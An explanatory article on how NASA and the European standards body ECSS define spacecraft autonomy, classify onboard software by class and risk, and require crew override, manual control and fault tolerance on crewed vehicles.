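# Autonomy in crewed and robotic spacecraft: how space agencies decide what onboard software may do

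## What autonomy means on a spacecraft

Spacecraft autonomy is the ability of a vehicle in space to operate without help from Earth. Every spacecraft has some. A Mars rover can steer around a boulder while its operators sleep, and a crewed capsule must be able to bring its astronauts home if its radio fails. Space agencies let robotic explorers choose routes and scientific targets, and sometimes revise their own plans, but on crewed ships they mostly use software with a narrow task, whose behaviour engineers can check before launch. Much of the confusion about this difference arises because people use "autonomous" to mean at least four different things.

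### Who controls a spacecraft

People on the ground, the crew if there is one, and onboard software can all control a spacecraft. For most of the history of spaceflight, people on the ground have had the largest share of control. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS 18890* (2024), India's adoption of an international standard from 2004, still describes operating a spacecraft as an activity that people perform from a mission control centre. Crewed programmes worked this way too. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy to Design into a Human Spaceflight Vehicle* (Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, 2003), a paper from NASA, the United States space agency, explains why. Apollo's computers were slow and short of memory, and President Kennedy's deadline left no time to improve them, so NASA gave flight controllers most of the decisions. The crew of Apollo 13 had to rely on those controllers when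 their ship failed. The Space Shuttle's designers had no such deadline, but they kept the arrangement because they had to hold down costs and their computers were still too weak.

Flying a spacecraft involves guidance, navigation and control. Navigation estimates where the craft is, how fast it is moving and which way it points. Guidance uses that estimate to compute a path to the destination, including when and in what direction to fire the engine. Control operates the engines and thrusters to keep the craft on that path. Proud and colleagues describe this as a background process, which keeps executing its programmed commands until a person or a higher-level program intervenes.

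Astronauts can take over one of these jobs and leave the rest to the machine. For example, the crew can bypass automated guidance and give instructions directly to the flight control system, so that a person chooses the path while the computer still operates the thrusters. NASA (2023) accepts this as a minimum form of manual flying in its technical requirements for human-rating, the process of certifying that a space system is safe enough to carry people.

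Distance limits what controllers on Earth can do. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, so they take about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, about 384,000 kilometres away, and about 2.6 seconds for the round trip. Mars is roughly 55 million to 400 million kilometres from Earth, depending on the planets' orbital positions, so the one-way delay ranges from about 3 to 22 minutes and the round trip from about 6 to 44. A controller on Earth can, with some patience, steer a vehicle on the Moon. But if a rover moving at 4 centimetres a second on Mars sent home a picture of a hazard, it would travel about 14 metres in the shortest round trip, and over 100 in the longest, before a command to stop could reach it.

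Contact is also sometimes lost altogether. During a solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and a planet, a spacecraft there may be out of contact for days or weeks. The European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations write common rules through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025) requires an uncrewed spacecraft to continue its normal work without contact for a period that each mission sets. For deep-space missions, this period is typically ten days plus the length of the longest conjunction.

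Engineers give a spacecraft a safe mode for serious faults that happen while it is out of contact. In safe mode, the craft stops its planned work, keeps power and communications going, and waits for instructions. ECSS defines safe mode as a state the craft can sustain alone for much longer than the ground needs to react, and in which operators can always reach it to begin recovery. The craft should enter safe mode rarely, and only for a fault in a function critical to the whole craft. Onboard software first tries to deal with a fault at the lowest level it can, for example by repeating a failed exchange on a data line. A fault that one level can't handle goes up to the next, and the highest level is the ground. Controllers decide when the craft leaves safe mode. They isolate the failed part and send a command, and the craft then completes the return to normal by itself.

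A robotic probe that waits in safe mode usually loses little besides observing time. Waiting is less adequate when people are aboard, because they still need air and warmth, and it isn't possible in the middle of a landing, with or without a crew.

### Automated and autonomous

In its human-rating standard, NASA calls a system or operation *automated* if a machine controls it instead of a person. It calls a space system *autonomous* if the system can operate without communication with, or real-time support from, mission control or any other system on Earth.

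Automation and autonomy can each occur without the other. If a controller in Houston commands the ship's computer to open a long series of valves, the sequence is automated but not autonomous, because it depended on Houston. If two astronauts behind the Moon, out of radio contact, work out a course correction and fire the engine by hand, the operation is autonomous in NASA's sense but hardly automated.

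The distinction matters because NASA requires a crewed system to be able to run, without Earth, every function whose loss would result in a catastrophic event. NASA defines such an event as the death or permanent disability of someone aboard, or the unplanned loss of a major element of the crewed system that could lead to either. The ship must also be able to abort its mission "autonomously" from Earth orbit, on the way to the Moon, from lunar orbit and during a lunar descent. These requirements do not imply that the software has much discretion, even though "autonomous" in everyday use describes a machine that directs itself. Software that holds cabin pressure steady through a radio blackout may do no more than open a valve at one pressure and close it at another. The same standard also requires that the crew be able to monitor, operate and control the ship wherever that would prevent a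 catastrophe.

NASA's own guidance is not consistent about what autonomy means. *HR-39*, the page of NASA's software engineering handbook devoted to this requirement, gives a rationale that also covers an absent or incapacitated crew, in which case the ship must be able to make itself safe without help from the crew or the ground. This demands much more of the software, because astronauts can still take charge when the radio fails but not when they are unconscious. The first task the page lists for developers is therefore to build control algorithms that manage critical functions without human intervention. The handbook is guidance, and the page repeats the Earth-only definition, so the requirement itself remains narrower. Still, an engineer who follows the handbook will build a more automated ship than the wording of the requirement calls for.

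*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets NASA's rules for crewed systems beyond low Earth orbit, except for the Orion capsule, its rocket and its ground systems. It uses a clearer term, "autonomous-from-Earth", with the same definition. Controlling a hazard may not require autonomy if the hazard develops slowly and the crew has another ship to go home in. Each programme determines how far autonomy should go beyond independence from Earth, with a goal of "full independence of critical functions from external control", though the note containing this goal does not specify whether an astronaut counts as external.

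The problem hardly arises on a robotic craft, which may be why people often use the two words interchangeably. ECSS defines onboard autonomy much as NASA does, as managing normal operations or contingencies without help from the ground for a given period. Software must do all of that work on a robotic craft, but on a crewed ship people can share it, and the definition does not specify how to divide it between them.

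### Four questions to ask of any function

An adequate description of an onboard function therefore has to specify whether Earth is out of the loop, meaning absent from the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting; whether the crew is out of the loop; how wide a range of choices the software has; and whether engineers wrote its rules by hand or it learned them from data.

The crew's share of control can vary by degrees. Proud and colleagues start from a ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At the lowest step the computer offers no help. At intermediate steps it proposes an action and carries it out if the human approves, or unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At the highest step it decides everything and acts without human input. The three engineers were designing flight software for a planned NASA vehicle, the Orbital Space Plane, and they objected to treating complete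 autonomy as the goal of every system. They wanted to set a level for each function, so they built an eight-level scale and applied it separately to observing, orienting (analysing what the observations mean), deciding and acting. In the acting column, level 3 means that the computer executes a decision after human approval. At level 6 it acts, informs the human and permits an override afterwards, and at level 8 it allows no human interaction. A designer can therefore let the computer gather all the data but leave the final command to a person.

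They raised the levels for two main reasons. Some decisions on which survival depends must be made in a split second, and the vehicle also had to be able to launch and rendezvous without a crew, as a rescue ship. For a later design, the Crew Exploration Vehicle, NASA had a Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool. *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions*, which discusses that tool, uses "automation" to mean the division of decision-making authority between humans and computers.

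Scales like these measure who has the authority but not how much there is to decide. A sealed thermostat belongs at the top of the acting column because it switches a heater with no human interaction, though it exercises no judgement. Breadth of choice therefore needs its own measure. The narrow end is *bounded autonomy*, in which software has a fixed task, stated limits on its outputs and a defined response when it crosses a limit. The wide end is *machine judgement*, in which software chooses among actions, routes or goals that its designers did not list one by one.

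Onboard software also differs in where its rules come from. Hand-written software follows rules that engineers write, such as treating any slope above a given angle as impassable. Learned software is trained instead. Engineers supply thousands of labelled pictures of terrain, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The resulting rule is encoded in those numbers rather than written by an engineer. Learned software does not necessarily have more freedom to choose than hand-written software. A learned component may only mark craters in an image, while a hand-written planner may have great freedom in ordering a day's work.

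The label "AI" does not help much in defining spacecraft autonomy. In *Space AI*, Wang (2025) counts the machine vision, hazard assessment and navigation of NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance rovers as AI-enabled autonomy, but defines AI broadly, to include reasoning and problem solving as well as learning from experience.

### The European levels

European engineers have a scale of their own for the normal running of a mission. ECSS sets out four levels:

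| Level | How the mission runs | What the craft must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Under ground control, with limited onboard capability for safety | Obey real-time control; execute stored commands for safety purposes |
| E2 | To a plan that the ground has made in advance | Hold commands in an onboard scheduler and release them later |
| E3 | Adaptively, in response to events | React to events; run stored control procedures |
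| E4 | Towards goals | Re-plan the mission around its goals |

At E2, the craft issues each stored command at a set time or position, whatever else has happened. At E3, it can respond to events, for instance by running a stored procedure when an instrument overheats. It can revise the plan itself only at E4. When ECSS replaced its 2008 edition in October 2025, it kept the four levels almost word for word but dropped two further grades that ECSS (2008) had set for faults, F1 for reaching a safe state and F2 for resuming normal operations.

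The E levels combine two of the four questions in a single number. From E1 to E4, people on Earth do less and the software decides more. The scale leaves out the crew because the standard covers only uncrewed craft. It also doesn't distinguish a learned planner from a hand-written one, since both would count as E4.

At every level of autonomy, including E4, ECSS requires that ground controllers be able to switch each autonomous function on or off. The rules for fault handling are stricter still, because the configuration in which an automatic response leaves the craft must be deterministic, so that engineers can know it in advance. A robotic explorer that may revise its own plan therefore still relies on tightly bounded software when its survival is at stake. The division between judgement and bounded behaviour exists within robotic explorers as well as between them and crewed ships.

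### Four functions compared

Two functions from crewed flight and two from robotic exploration show how the answers can come apart.

| Function | Earth out of the loop? | Crew out of the loop? | Width of choice | Hand-written or learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic launch abort | Yes, though the ground can also start one | Yes, though the crew can also start one | Very narrow: abort or continue | Hand-written limits are enough |
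| Position fix from a picture of the Moon | Yes | Yes for the calculation | Very narrow: one estimate by a fixed method | Hand-written geometry is enough |
| Rover steering round a rock | Yes during the drive; Earth sets the destination | No crew aboard | Wider: any safe path to a given place | Either could work |
| Rover picking a rock to study | Yes at the moment of choice; Earth sets the criteria | No crew aboard | Wider again: which object deserves attention | Either could work |

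Launch aborts show that software can have high authority but little choice. NASA requires an abort to start automatically when the system detects an impending catastrophic failure of the rocket, because people may not react in time. Few actions on a crewed spacecraft have graver consequences, and the software may take this one without human approval. But it has only two outcomes to choose between, and engineers can examine both before flight.

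A position fix involves even less discretion, because the software makes no decision about where to go. On a spacecraft such as Orion, it finds the Moon's edge in a picture and uses the position and size of the disc to calculate the Moon's direction and distance.

People on Earth tell the rover where to go, but it has to find a path that nobody specified in advance. When it picks its own rock to target, the software also sets part of the goal. Steering looks like E3 and target selection is closer to E4, but these matches are approximate because ECSS grades how a mission is run, not single functions.

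Neither task shows whether a rover's software is learned. A rover can find its way around a rock with a trained network or with a rule that compares the rock's height with the clearance under the chassis. Only the design of the particular rover shows which one it uses.

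## How agencies classify missions and their software

Developers have to show that a program works before it flies. How much proof NASA requires depends on where the program will run and what could happen if it fails. A tool that sorts pictures on a scientist's computer needs far less proof than a program that navigates a crewed spacecraft. NASA uses three labels to decide how much proof to require. A software class, from A to F, reflects the kind of system a program belongs to. A risk class, from A to D, applies to a whole robotic mission or instrument and reflects how much risk of failure NASA will accept. The label "safety-critical" applies to any program that could contribute to a hazard or has to control one.

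The letters of the two scales don't match. A robotic mission in risk Class A, where NASA accepts the least risk, carries Class B flight software because NASA reserves software Class A for human spaceflight.

### NASA's software classes

NASA (2022) defines the software classes in NPR 7150.2D, *Software Engineering Requirements*, a directive that took effect in March 2022 and expires in March 2027.

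| Class | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Software that a crewed mission needs to operate its vehicle, keep the crew's environment safe or achieve its main objectives | Navigation, life support, docking, choice of abort mode |
| B | The equivalent for uncrewed spacecraft, and for NASA's largest aircraft projects | A rover's guidance, fault protection, primary instruments |
| C | Secondary instruments and objectives, processing of mission data, testing of space systems, smaller aircraft | CubeSat software, simulators for testing Class A or B software |
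| D | Ground tools for engineering and secondary science, minor aircraft functions | Design tools, problem-report databases |
| E | Design concepts and small analyses that do not support operations | Early prototypes, file converters |
| F | Business and office computing | Payroll, the public website |

Class A also includes software outside the ship, such as the mission control software that sends commands to a crewed spacecraft and the simulators that flight controllers rely on when they call for an abort during ascent. Some software aboard a crewed ship is not Class A because the mission doesn't need it. NASA gives the example of an astronaut's iPod. A project often contains software of several classes. The project manager assigns the classes, choosing the higher one when two seem to fit, and NASA's engineering and safety authorities must agree.

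Tashakkor counted the directive's software engineering requirements for each class in *Verification and Validation of the OS for NASA*, a 2024 talk on using Linux in NASA projects. Classes A and B both have 101, Class C has 93, Class D has 65 and Class E has 12. If robotic explorers exercise more judgement than crewed ships, the number of requirements can't be the reason.

Some of the shared requirements are stricter for Class A. NASA requires developers to have a rating on the Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), a scale of how well an organisation manages its software work. The rating must come from an appraiser certified by the CMMI Institute. A developer of Class A software needs level 3, while level 2 is enough for most Class B software. For Class B but not Class A, NASA can also buy software from an unrated supplier that is the best in its field, if an evaluator examines the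 supplier's practices and the project deals with any deficiencies.

Human-rating makes the larger difference. NASA's *Human Rated Software Requirements*, a page of its software handbook, identifies 14 requirements in the human-rating standard as specifically related to software. Developers of human-rated software must meet these as well as the Class A requirements.

### The safety-critical label

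Engineers decide whether software is safety-critical through a hazard analysis, which identifies how each danger could arise and what would prevent it. According to Tashakkor, software is safety-critical if it can cause or contribute to a hazard, controls a hazard or a safety-critical function, limits the damage afterwards, or detects and corrects a dangerous state. The analysis should also consider other independent protection, such as a physical barrier or a separate program.

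NASA sets the minimum requirements for software based on both its class and whether it is safety-critical. Software in any class from A to D can be safety-critical. If a Class E program turns out to be safety-critical, the project has to move it to Class D or higher.

NASA's strictest code-testing requirement applies because software is labeled safety-critical, not because it is Class A. Every safety-critical component must have 100 percent coverage under a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Testers have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program opens a valve only if the pressure is high and a hatch is closed. Three tests are enough. The valve must open when both conditions are true, and it must stay shut when only the pressure condition is false and when only the hatch condition is false. Testing every combination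 of *n* conditions would take 2ⁿ tests, but MC/DC can need as few as *n* + 1, so a decision with ten conditions may need 11 tests instead of 1,024.

NASA also limits each safety-critical component to a cyclomatic complexity of 15, meaning at most 15 independent paths through its code. Code with fewer paths is easier to test, and errors in it are less likely to go unnoticed.

Twelve further design rules apply to both mission-critical and safety-critical software, so a rover's driving program would normally have to follow them even though nobody is aboard. The software must start and stop in a known safe state, check its inputs and outputs, and respond to a fault quickly enough to prevent a hazard. No single software event may set off an identified hazard. An operator must take at least two independent actions to override a software function, which guards against accidental overrides.

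### Risk classes for robotic missions

NASA's risk classes come from *Risk Classification for NASA Payloads*, NPR 8705.4B (NASA, 2024), which replaced a 2021 version in November 2024. They cover robotic missions and instruments, including those carried on crewed vehicles, but not the crewed vehicles themselves.

| Risk class | Risk NASA accepts | Typical mission | Failures the design must tolerate | Flight software |
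|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lowest | Very high priority, over 5 years | Any that would defeat the mission's objectives, injure people or damage other property | Class B |
| B | Low | High priority, 3 to 5 years | Those that threaten the mission's success criteria, people or other property | Class B |
| C | Moderate | Medium priority, 1 to 3 years | Those that threaten people or other property; the project decides about the rest | Class B |
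| D | High | Lower priority, under 1 year | Those that threaten people or other property | Class C |

The head of the NASA directorate that sponsors a mission chooses its class, weighing priority, lifetime, complexity and cost. No single factor decides the class, so a ten-year mission can be Class C and a two-month mission can be Class A. Project managers can combine components built to different classes, as long as the whole meets the intent of the mission's class.

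In Class D, budget and schedule count for more than technical goals. An earlier NASA policy reduced the reviews and documents for these missions so that their teams could try new approaches, SpaceNews reported. Thomas Zurbuchen, then NASA's head of science, said the agency wanted to avoid "over-managing" them. NASA accepts that a Class D probe may fail at its task, but still requires it to meet the same safety rules for the launch site and the public as a flagship mission.

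The classes are less exact than they look in the table. A NASA presentation (2023), written under the previous version of the directive, described the differences between them as more psychological and cultural than quantitative. Managers of a Class A mission tolerate large overruns to bring technical risk close to zero, while managers of a Class D mission have little money or time to do so. A risk class therefore indicates how hard a team should work to prevent failure, rather than a permitted probability of failure.

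For software, the important boundary is between risk classes C and D. A billion-dollar orbiter and a modest probe in risk class C both use Class B flight software. Only missions in risk class D use Class C software, so they have the lightest requirements for a team that wants to try an unfamiliar kind of onboard software.

### Independent checks and waivers

NASA requires some projects to undergo independent verification and validation (IV&V) in addition to the developers' own testing. Verification checks that software meets its requirements, and validation checks that it does what the mission needs. The organisation that performs IV&V must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. The requirement applies to projects in Category 1, the top tier of a separate ranking based largely on cost and priority, and to Category 2 projects in risk Class A or B. Officials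 can also select other projects for IV&V, but the directive is inconsistent about which officials can do so. Its main text lists the head of the mission directorate, while a table at the back lists the agency's safety chief.

Almost every requirement is open to negotiation. NASA calls this "tailoring", and a project that wants to change or drop a requirement has to submit its reasons and an evaluation of the risk. Who decides depends on the requirement:

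- For most software requirements, the engineering and safety authorities at the project's own NASA centre decide.
- For the developer's maturity rating, the decision rests with the chief engineer's and safety offices at NASA headquarters.
- For IV&V, the agency's Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance has the final decision.
- For MC/DC below 100 percent, the technical authorities must approve a written rationale. A project manager can approve a component that exceeds the complexity limit.
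- For the risk-class directive itself, NASA gives approval to the Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance.

When a change would put people at risk, those people or their official spokesperson must also formally agree to it, along with their chain of management. On a crewed spacecraft, this means the astronauts or their representative can veto a software waiver that affects their safety.

### The European categories

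ECSS, the European standards body, also grades software from A to D, but by what a failure could cause rather than by the kind of mission. Category A covers catastrophic consequences, including the death of a person. Category B covers critical consequences such as the loss of the mission, Category C major degradation of the mission, and Category D minor effects. The main control software of an uncrewed probe would thus often be in Category B, the same letter as in NASA's scheme.

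This one scale covers much of what NASA divides between the software class and the safety-critical label. ECSS requires full MC/DC for Category A. For Category B it requires tests that execute every statement and every outcome of each decision, and for the two lower categories the supplier and customer agree on a target. Engineers can place software one category lower if something else, such as a hardware device or an operating procedure, would prevent the harm. A European team can therefore reduce the verification a program needs by adding a reliable backup. In NASA's scheme a backup may affect the hazard analysis, but navigation software that a crewed mission needs remains Class A.

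### One program in three places

A program that recognises craters in pictures could be used in three ways. A scientist could use it on the ground to count craters in old images. Engineers could build it into a camera on a low-cost probe to pick out the most interesting pictures to send home. A crewed ship could use it to recognise landmarks and work out its position. The table gives the likely NASA requirements for each use, assuming that an error could create a hazard only in the third.

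| | Ground tool | Camera on a risk Class D probe | Crewed navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software class | D | C | A, and safety-critical |
| Requirements in the directive | Up to 65 | Up to 93 | Up to 101, plus the 14 for human-rating |
| Developer's maturity rating | None | None | Level 3 |
| IV&V | No | Only if officials select the project | Yes, for a Category 1 project |
| MC/DC | Not required | Not required | 100 percent |
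| Traceability records | Requirements linked to hazards, tests and defects | The same, plus links to higher-level requirements, design and code | As for the probe |
| Who may grant relief | The NASA centre | The NASA centre for most requirements | The centre or headquarters, with the consent of those at risk |

Small changes in how the program is used can change its class. If the scientist only wanted to see whether the idea worked, the program could be Class E, with 12 requirements. If the camera were a primary instrument on a flagship mission, its software would be Class B and would probably need IV&V. The crater-finding method might be identical in every case, but a mistake that delays the scientist by a few minutes could put the crew on the wrong course.

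### How the rules apply to AI

None of the requirements in NASA's software directive mentions artificial intelligence or machine learning. But the directive defines software to include the data a computer needs to operate, which appears to cover the weights of a trained neural network. If so, a crater detector that uses such a network would have to meet the same requirements as a hand-written one, and several of those requirements directly affect how engineers build learned software.

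Many teams begin with a network that someone else has trained. NASA requires a project to test reused or off-the-shelf software to the same level as software written for the purpose. Tashakkor cites the failure of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up on its first flight in 1996 after its builders reused guidance software from Ariane 4 without testing it properly against the new rocket's trajectory. A network trained on pictures from one mission could fail on another for a similar reason.

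NASA also requires projects to validate the tools they use to develop software, which would include the programs that train a network. If another tool converts the network into source code, the project must verify that code to the same standard as hand-written code, and the supplier must give NASA access to the models and data used in the conversion. It is less clear whether training itself counts as automatic code generation, and so whether the supplier would have to provide the training pictures too. If engineers later send the spacecraft an updated network, it needs acceptance tests under normal and abnormal conditions.

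Other requirements fit learned software poorly. Developers of flight software have to trace each software requirement through the design to the code, but no particular part of a trained network corresponds to a requirement such as recognising craters in low sunlight. MC/DC measures how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in code, but a typical network consists mostly of multiplication and addition, with few explicit decisions. Testers could therefore reach 100 percent coverage and still learn little about whether the network recognises craters correctly.

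The twelve design rules are easier to apply because engineers can satisfy many of them with ordinary code around the network. For example, a hand-written check could reject a physically impossible position, and the ship could then switch to another navigation method. Crewed ships already tend to use this kind of bounded autonomy, and it would let a network contribute to navigation while allowing other software to overrule it.

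The human-rating standard does not ban learned software either. Among other things, it requires that the spacecraft be able to mitigate hazardous behaviour by critical software, whatever method produced that software. Guidance written specifically for machine learning is less binding than these documents. NASA's software handbook and ECSS's machine-learning handbook offer only recommendations, so neither could forbid a learned component by itself.

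A team could therefore put a learned component in a crewed ship's navigation, but only after meeting a heavy burden of proof. It would need either to satisfy requirements designed for hand-written code or to persuade NASA's technical authorities to accept other evidence. If relying on that evidence increased the risk to the crew, the astronauts or their representative would also have to agree.

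## What human-rating rules require of automation and crew control

Software that meets every requirement can still fail in flight, so NASA's human-rating requirements cover the spacecraft as well as its software. They specify how many failures the spacecraft must survive, what must happen when a computer gives a wrong answer, and when astronauts must be able to take over. NASA published them as a technical standard, NASA-STD-8719.29, in December 2023, but moved them unchanged from an older directive. It deferred numerous comments from its own experts to a future revision that would take account of its lunar programme and commercial partners.

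Most requirements consist of one sentence and a longer explanation of its purpose. They leave much to the designers, who must agree with NASA's technical authorities on how to apply them to a particular spacecraft. These authorities oversee engineering, safety and health independently of the programme building the spacecraft.

### Surviving a failure

A crewed system must tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophic event. Engineers use design and safety analyses to determine which functions need more protection. NASA exempts primary structure, pressure vessel walls and pressurised pipes from this requirement if designers build them to approved standards and margins. Any other exemption needs the agreement of the technical authorities and of the director of NASA's Johnson Space Center, who accepts the risk to the crew.

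Duplicate units alone don't satisfy the requirement, because identical units can fail for the same reason, especially in conditions nobody expected. A backup built differently from the primary system is less likely to share its weakness. Russia's Soyuz capsule, for example, normally steers during its return to Earth, but it can follow an unsteered ballistic path if its main attitude control fails. The two systems also have to be physically separate, because a single severed cable duct could disable both if it carried their power. NASA also warns that extra redundancy adds weight and complexity, which can make the whole ship less safe.

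Emergency equipment does not count towards failure tolerance, so a builder can't make up for an unreliable rocket by adding a good escape system. A fire may overwhelm an extinguisher, and a launch abort system can save the crew from an exploding rocket but can't prevent the explosion.

Human-rating rules still leave room for argument, as NASA's current lunar programme shows. SpaceX is building a version of its Starship to land astronauts on the Moon, with a cabin about 115 feet (35 metres) above the ground. The crew will use an elevator, and at present they have no other way back up if it fails. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) reports that SpaceX is relying on a robust elevator with redundant mechanisms, while NASA treats the elevator as a top risk and is working with the company on another way in. The Space Review concluded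 that the proposed elevator fails the single-failure requirement. That may be too strong, since NASA accepts redundant parts as one form of failure tolerance. But a second motor would not help if the elevator car jammed in its track, so whether the design meets the requirement depends on which failures the engineers agree to consider.

### When software is the thing that fails

NASA requires developers to mitigate hazardous behaviour by critical software wherever that behaviour would lead to a catastrophe. The requirement covers software on the ground as well as on the spacecraft, and wrong outputs as well as crashes. NASA's reason is that it is very hard to prove that complex software will never behave hazardously. Developers must still try to prevent such behaviour, but the spacecraft also needs a way to cope with it if they fail.

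Several computers that run the same program and compare their answers can outvote one with a damaged chip, but a mistake in the program affects all of them. A division by zero, for instance, could stop every computer at the same moment, which engineers call a common-mode failure. In the worst case the only remedy is to restart the computers, and during a landing there might not be enough time.

For deep-space systems, Bayt sets out three ways to deal with common-mode software failure. The preferred one is a separate means of performing the function, possibly with different software, that fully controls the hazard. Orion has separate requirements but takes a similar approach with its backup flight computer. If the danger develops slowly enough, engineers can instead plan to restart or repair the software before anyone is harmed. Where neither is practical, the programme can ask for an exemption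 and accept the risk. It must then justify the risk and design the software so that the crew or the ship can recover it from any faulty state. Bayt calls the parts of a flight in which a common-mode failure would leave too little time to respond "blackout zones".

These rules do not directly limit how much discretion the primary software may have. In principle, a planner with wide discretion could fly on a crewed ship if a dissimilar backup could take over in time. But the planner's errors would have to be detected first. Cabin pressure can be checked against fixed limits, while a novel plan has no such simple test. The rules therefore indirectly favour bounded autonomy.

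NASA requires designers to plan for human error as well as equipment failure. A spacecraft must tolerate at least one inadvertent action by an operator without a catastrophe, even when another part of the system has already failed. Operators include controllers on Earth as well as astronauts. For deep-space systems, designers must first try to prevent human error, then make it less likely and give people a way to notice and correct it, and finally limit the damage. An astronaut's ability to take over from a computer must fit within these safeguards.

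### Overriding a decision and steering the ship

The crew has two main forms of authority over automation. Astronauts must be able to override the ship's high-level automated decisions, such as starting an abort, reconfiguring the ship's systems or switching to another flight mode. They must also be able to steer the ship by controlling its path and its attitude, the direction it points. Astronauts can override the software without steering the ship, for example by cancelling a mode change.

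Under either form of authority, the crew must be able to bring about the result they need, but designers don't have to provide a switch for every valve. NASA gives the example of propellant valves that a computer adjusts to regulate an engine. A person probably couldn't operate them one by one, so designers can provide a throttle that moves them together. More generally, the crew must be able to monitor, operate and control a system if this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. Designers may take human reaction time into account when they decide what to provide.

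NASA requires a manual override only when switching to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe. For example, if a lander is a few metres above the ground and its computer is adjusting the engine many times a second, a sudden handover could cause the crash the astronaut was trying to prevent. The programme and the technical authorities have to agree on how to implement the override and record it in the spacecraft's certification plan, so designers should settle such cases before flight.

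The rules don't require manual steering during the atmospheric part of a launch from Earth, roughly the first 100,000 feet (30 kilometres), if engineers have determined that structural and thermal limits cancel out its benefits. A rocket in this phase must stay very close to a planned path or the air may break it apart, and the crew usually know that path only from the guidance software. If they can only follow the software's instructions by hand, they gain nothing over letting the computer steer. The requirement also doesn't apply when there is nothing to steer, such as when a capsule is hanging from its parachutes.

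NASA defines manual control of the flight path as the ability to fly any path within the capability of the flight control system, including paths that the guidance software would never generate. For other phases of powered flight, choosing from options prepared by that software therefore does not count as manual control. For example, a lander's navigation software might overestimate its altitude by 100 metres while the guidance software gives the crew a choice of three landing sites. All three descent paths would start from the same wrong altitude, so the crew would be relying on the error whichever site they chose.

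The minimum form of manual flying, which bypasses only guidance, would protect the crew from this error because they could look out of the window, see that the ground was too close and increase thrust. It would not help if the flight control software stopped working, since that software still operates the thrusters. NASA considers an independent flight control system the most robust solution because it lets the crew bypass failures in guidance, navigation and flight control together. NASA does not require one, so two spacecraft can both comply while giving their crews very different protection.

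Manual control also has to be usable. The crew need instruments, displays, video or windows that show them where they are and how the ship is responding, and engineers have to verify these aids in a cockpit. The ship must have Level 1 handling qualities on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how well they can perform a task and how hard they have to work at it. Ratings run from 1, the best, to 10, for a craft that the pilot can't keep under control. Level 1 covers ratings of 1 to 3 and means that the handling is satisfactory without improvement. At Level 2, which covers ratings of 4 to 6, a pilot can still do the task adequately but has to compensate for noticeable faults.

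NASA chose Level 1 because it is the accepted standard for military aircraft in most situations. Level 2 may be enough if a manoeuvre is inherently difficult or a failure has degraded the flight controls. A crew are most likely to take over when something has gone wrong. If only the guidance software has failed, the controls may be undamaged, and the ship should still handle at Level 1. But after a thruster failure, the astronauts may have to fly a ship that is harder to control than Level 1 allows.

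### Who can stop a launch

A launch failure brings several of these requirements together. Suppose that a rocket carrying a crewed capsule is about a minute into its flight when the pressure in one engine starts to fall. Several parties may respond:

| Who or what | Starting an abort | Stopping an automatic abort |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard monitoring software | Must start one when it detects an impending catastrophic failure | No specific requirement |
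| Crew | Must be able to start one | Must be able to, unless the change to manual control would cause a catastrophe |
| Ground controllers | Must be able to start one | No specific requirement |
| A command to destroy the rocket | Must start one automatically, with enough delay for the capsule to get away | No specific requirement |

If the falling pressure indicates that the engine is about to explode, the software must start the abort without waiting for the crew or ground controllers. The programme decides which measurements to monitor, and NASA acknowledges that no system will detect every dangerous failure before it happens. The crew and ground controllers can also start an abort because they will probably have more information than the software. A controller might see a dangerous trend in data that the software does not use, and an astronaut might feel a vibration.

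Safety officers can send a destruct command to protect people on the ground if the rocket leaves its safe course, but the command must not destroy the rocket until the capsule has had time to escape. The programme chooses whether the abort begins when the rocket receives the command to arm the explosives or the command to fire them.

A faulty sensor could trigger an abort even though the engine is healthy. An unnecessary abort is dangerous too, and NASA lists automated abort initiation among the decisions the crew must be able to override. A note in the abort requirements cites the wrong paragraph for this power, one about emergency equipment, but the override requirement itself is clear. It can't mean that the software must wait for the crew's consent, because that would defeat the purpose of an automatic abort. Once the capsule has separated, cancelling the escape could be fatal, so the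 exception would apply.

Ground controllers have a weaker basis than the crew does for stopping an automated abort, because only the crew's override requirement mentions automated aborts specifically. A programme could still justify giving ground controllers that power under NASA's general requirement that people be able to control parts of the ship remotely when this would prevent an abort.

The astronauts can stop the abort, but the rocket's automated guidance would then continue the flight. Because they are still in the lower atmosphere, the programme may have given them no manual steering.

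NASA justifies its insistence on abort systems by citing the loss of one Space Shuttle during ascent and two Soyuz launch failures in which abort systems saved the crews. These cases are good evidence that crews need a way to escape, but they are less useful for deciding how to divide authority over an abort, because NASA's summary does not specify who or what started each abort.

### Crews beyond Earth orbit

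Bayt keeps most of the same requirements for deep-space systems but requires more automation during ascent from the Moon. Once the ascent has begun, the ship must be able to complete it without help from the crew or communication with anyone else. Astronauts may be unable to send commands quickly enough, or the forces of the ascent may temporarily incapacitate them. Contact with Earth may also fail just when the crew need to leave quickly. The ascent software must therefore be automated as well as autonomous from Earth, although the crew may still override it and steer.

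This goes further than the general requirement for independence from Earth, which an astronaut's own actions can satisfy. NASA first clarified the general requirement for deep-space systems in 2021, and the 2024 revision better explains how to apply it when controlling hazards. The requirement covers functions that the crew would need in contingencies and aborts. The goal is to include all such cases, but each programme decides how much it can cover. Each programme also decides how much of a lunar descent its abort capability can cover, although NASA's goal is for an abort to be possible throughout. Such an abort includes meeting the spacecraft that will take the crew home.

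When an uncrewed craft approaches a crewed one under its own power, the crew must also be able to monitor its path and, at a minimum, command it to hold or stop, continue, or break away. These commands alone would not satisfy the requirement for manual control of the crew's own ship. The difference makes sense because stopping the visiting craft or sending it away is usually enough to protect the crew, so they don't need to learn to fly it.

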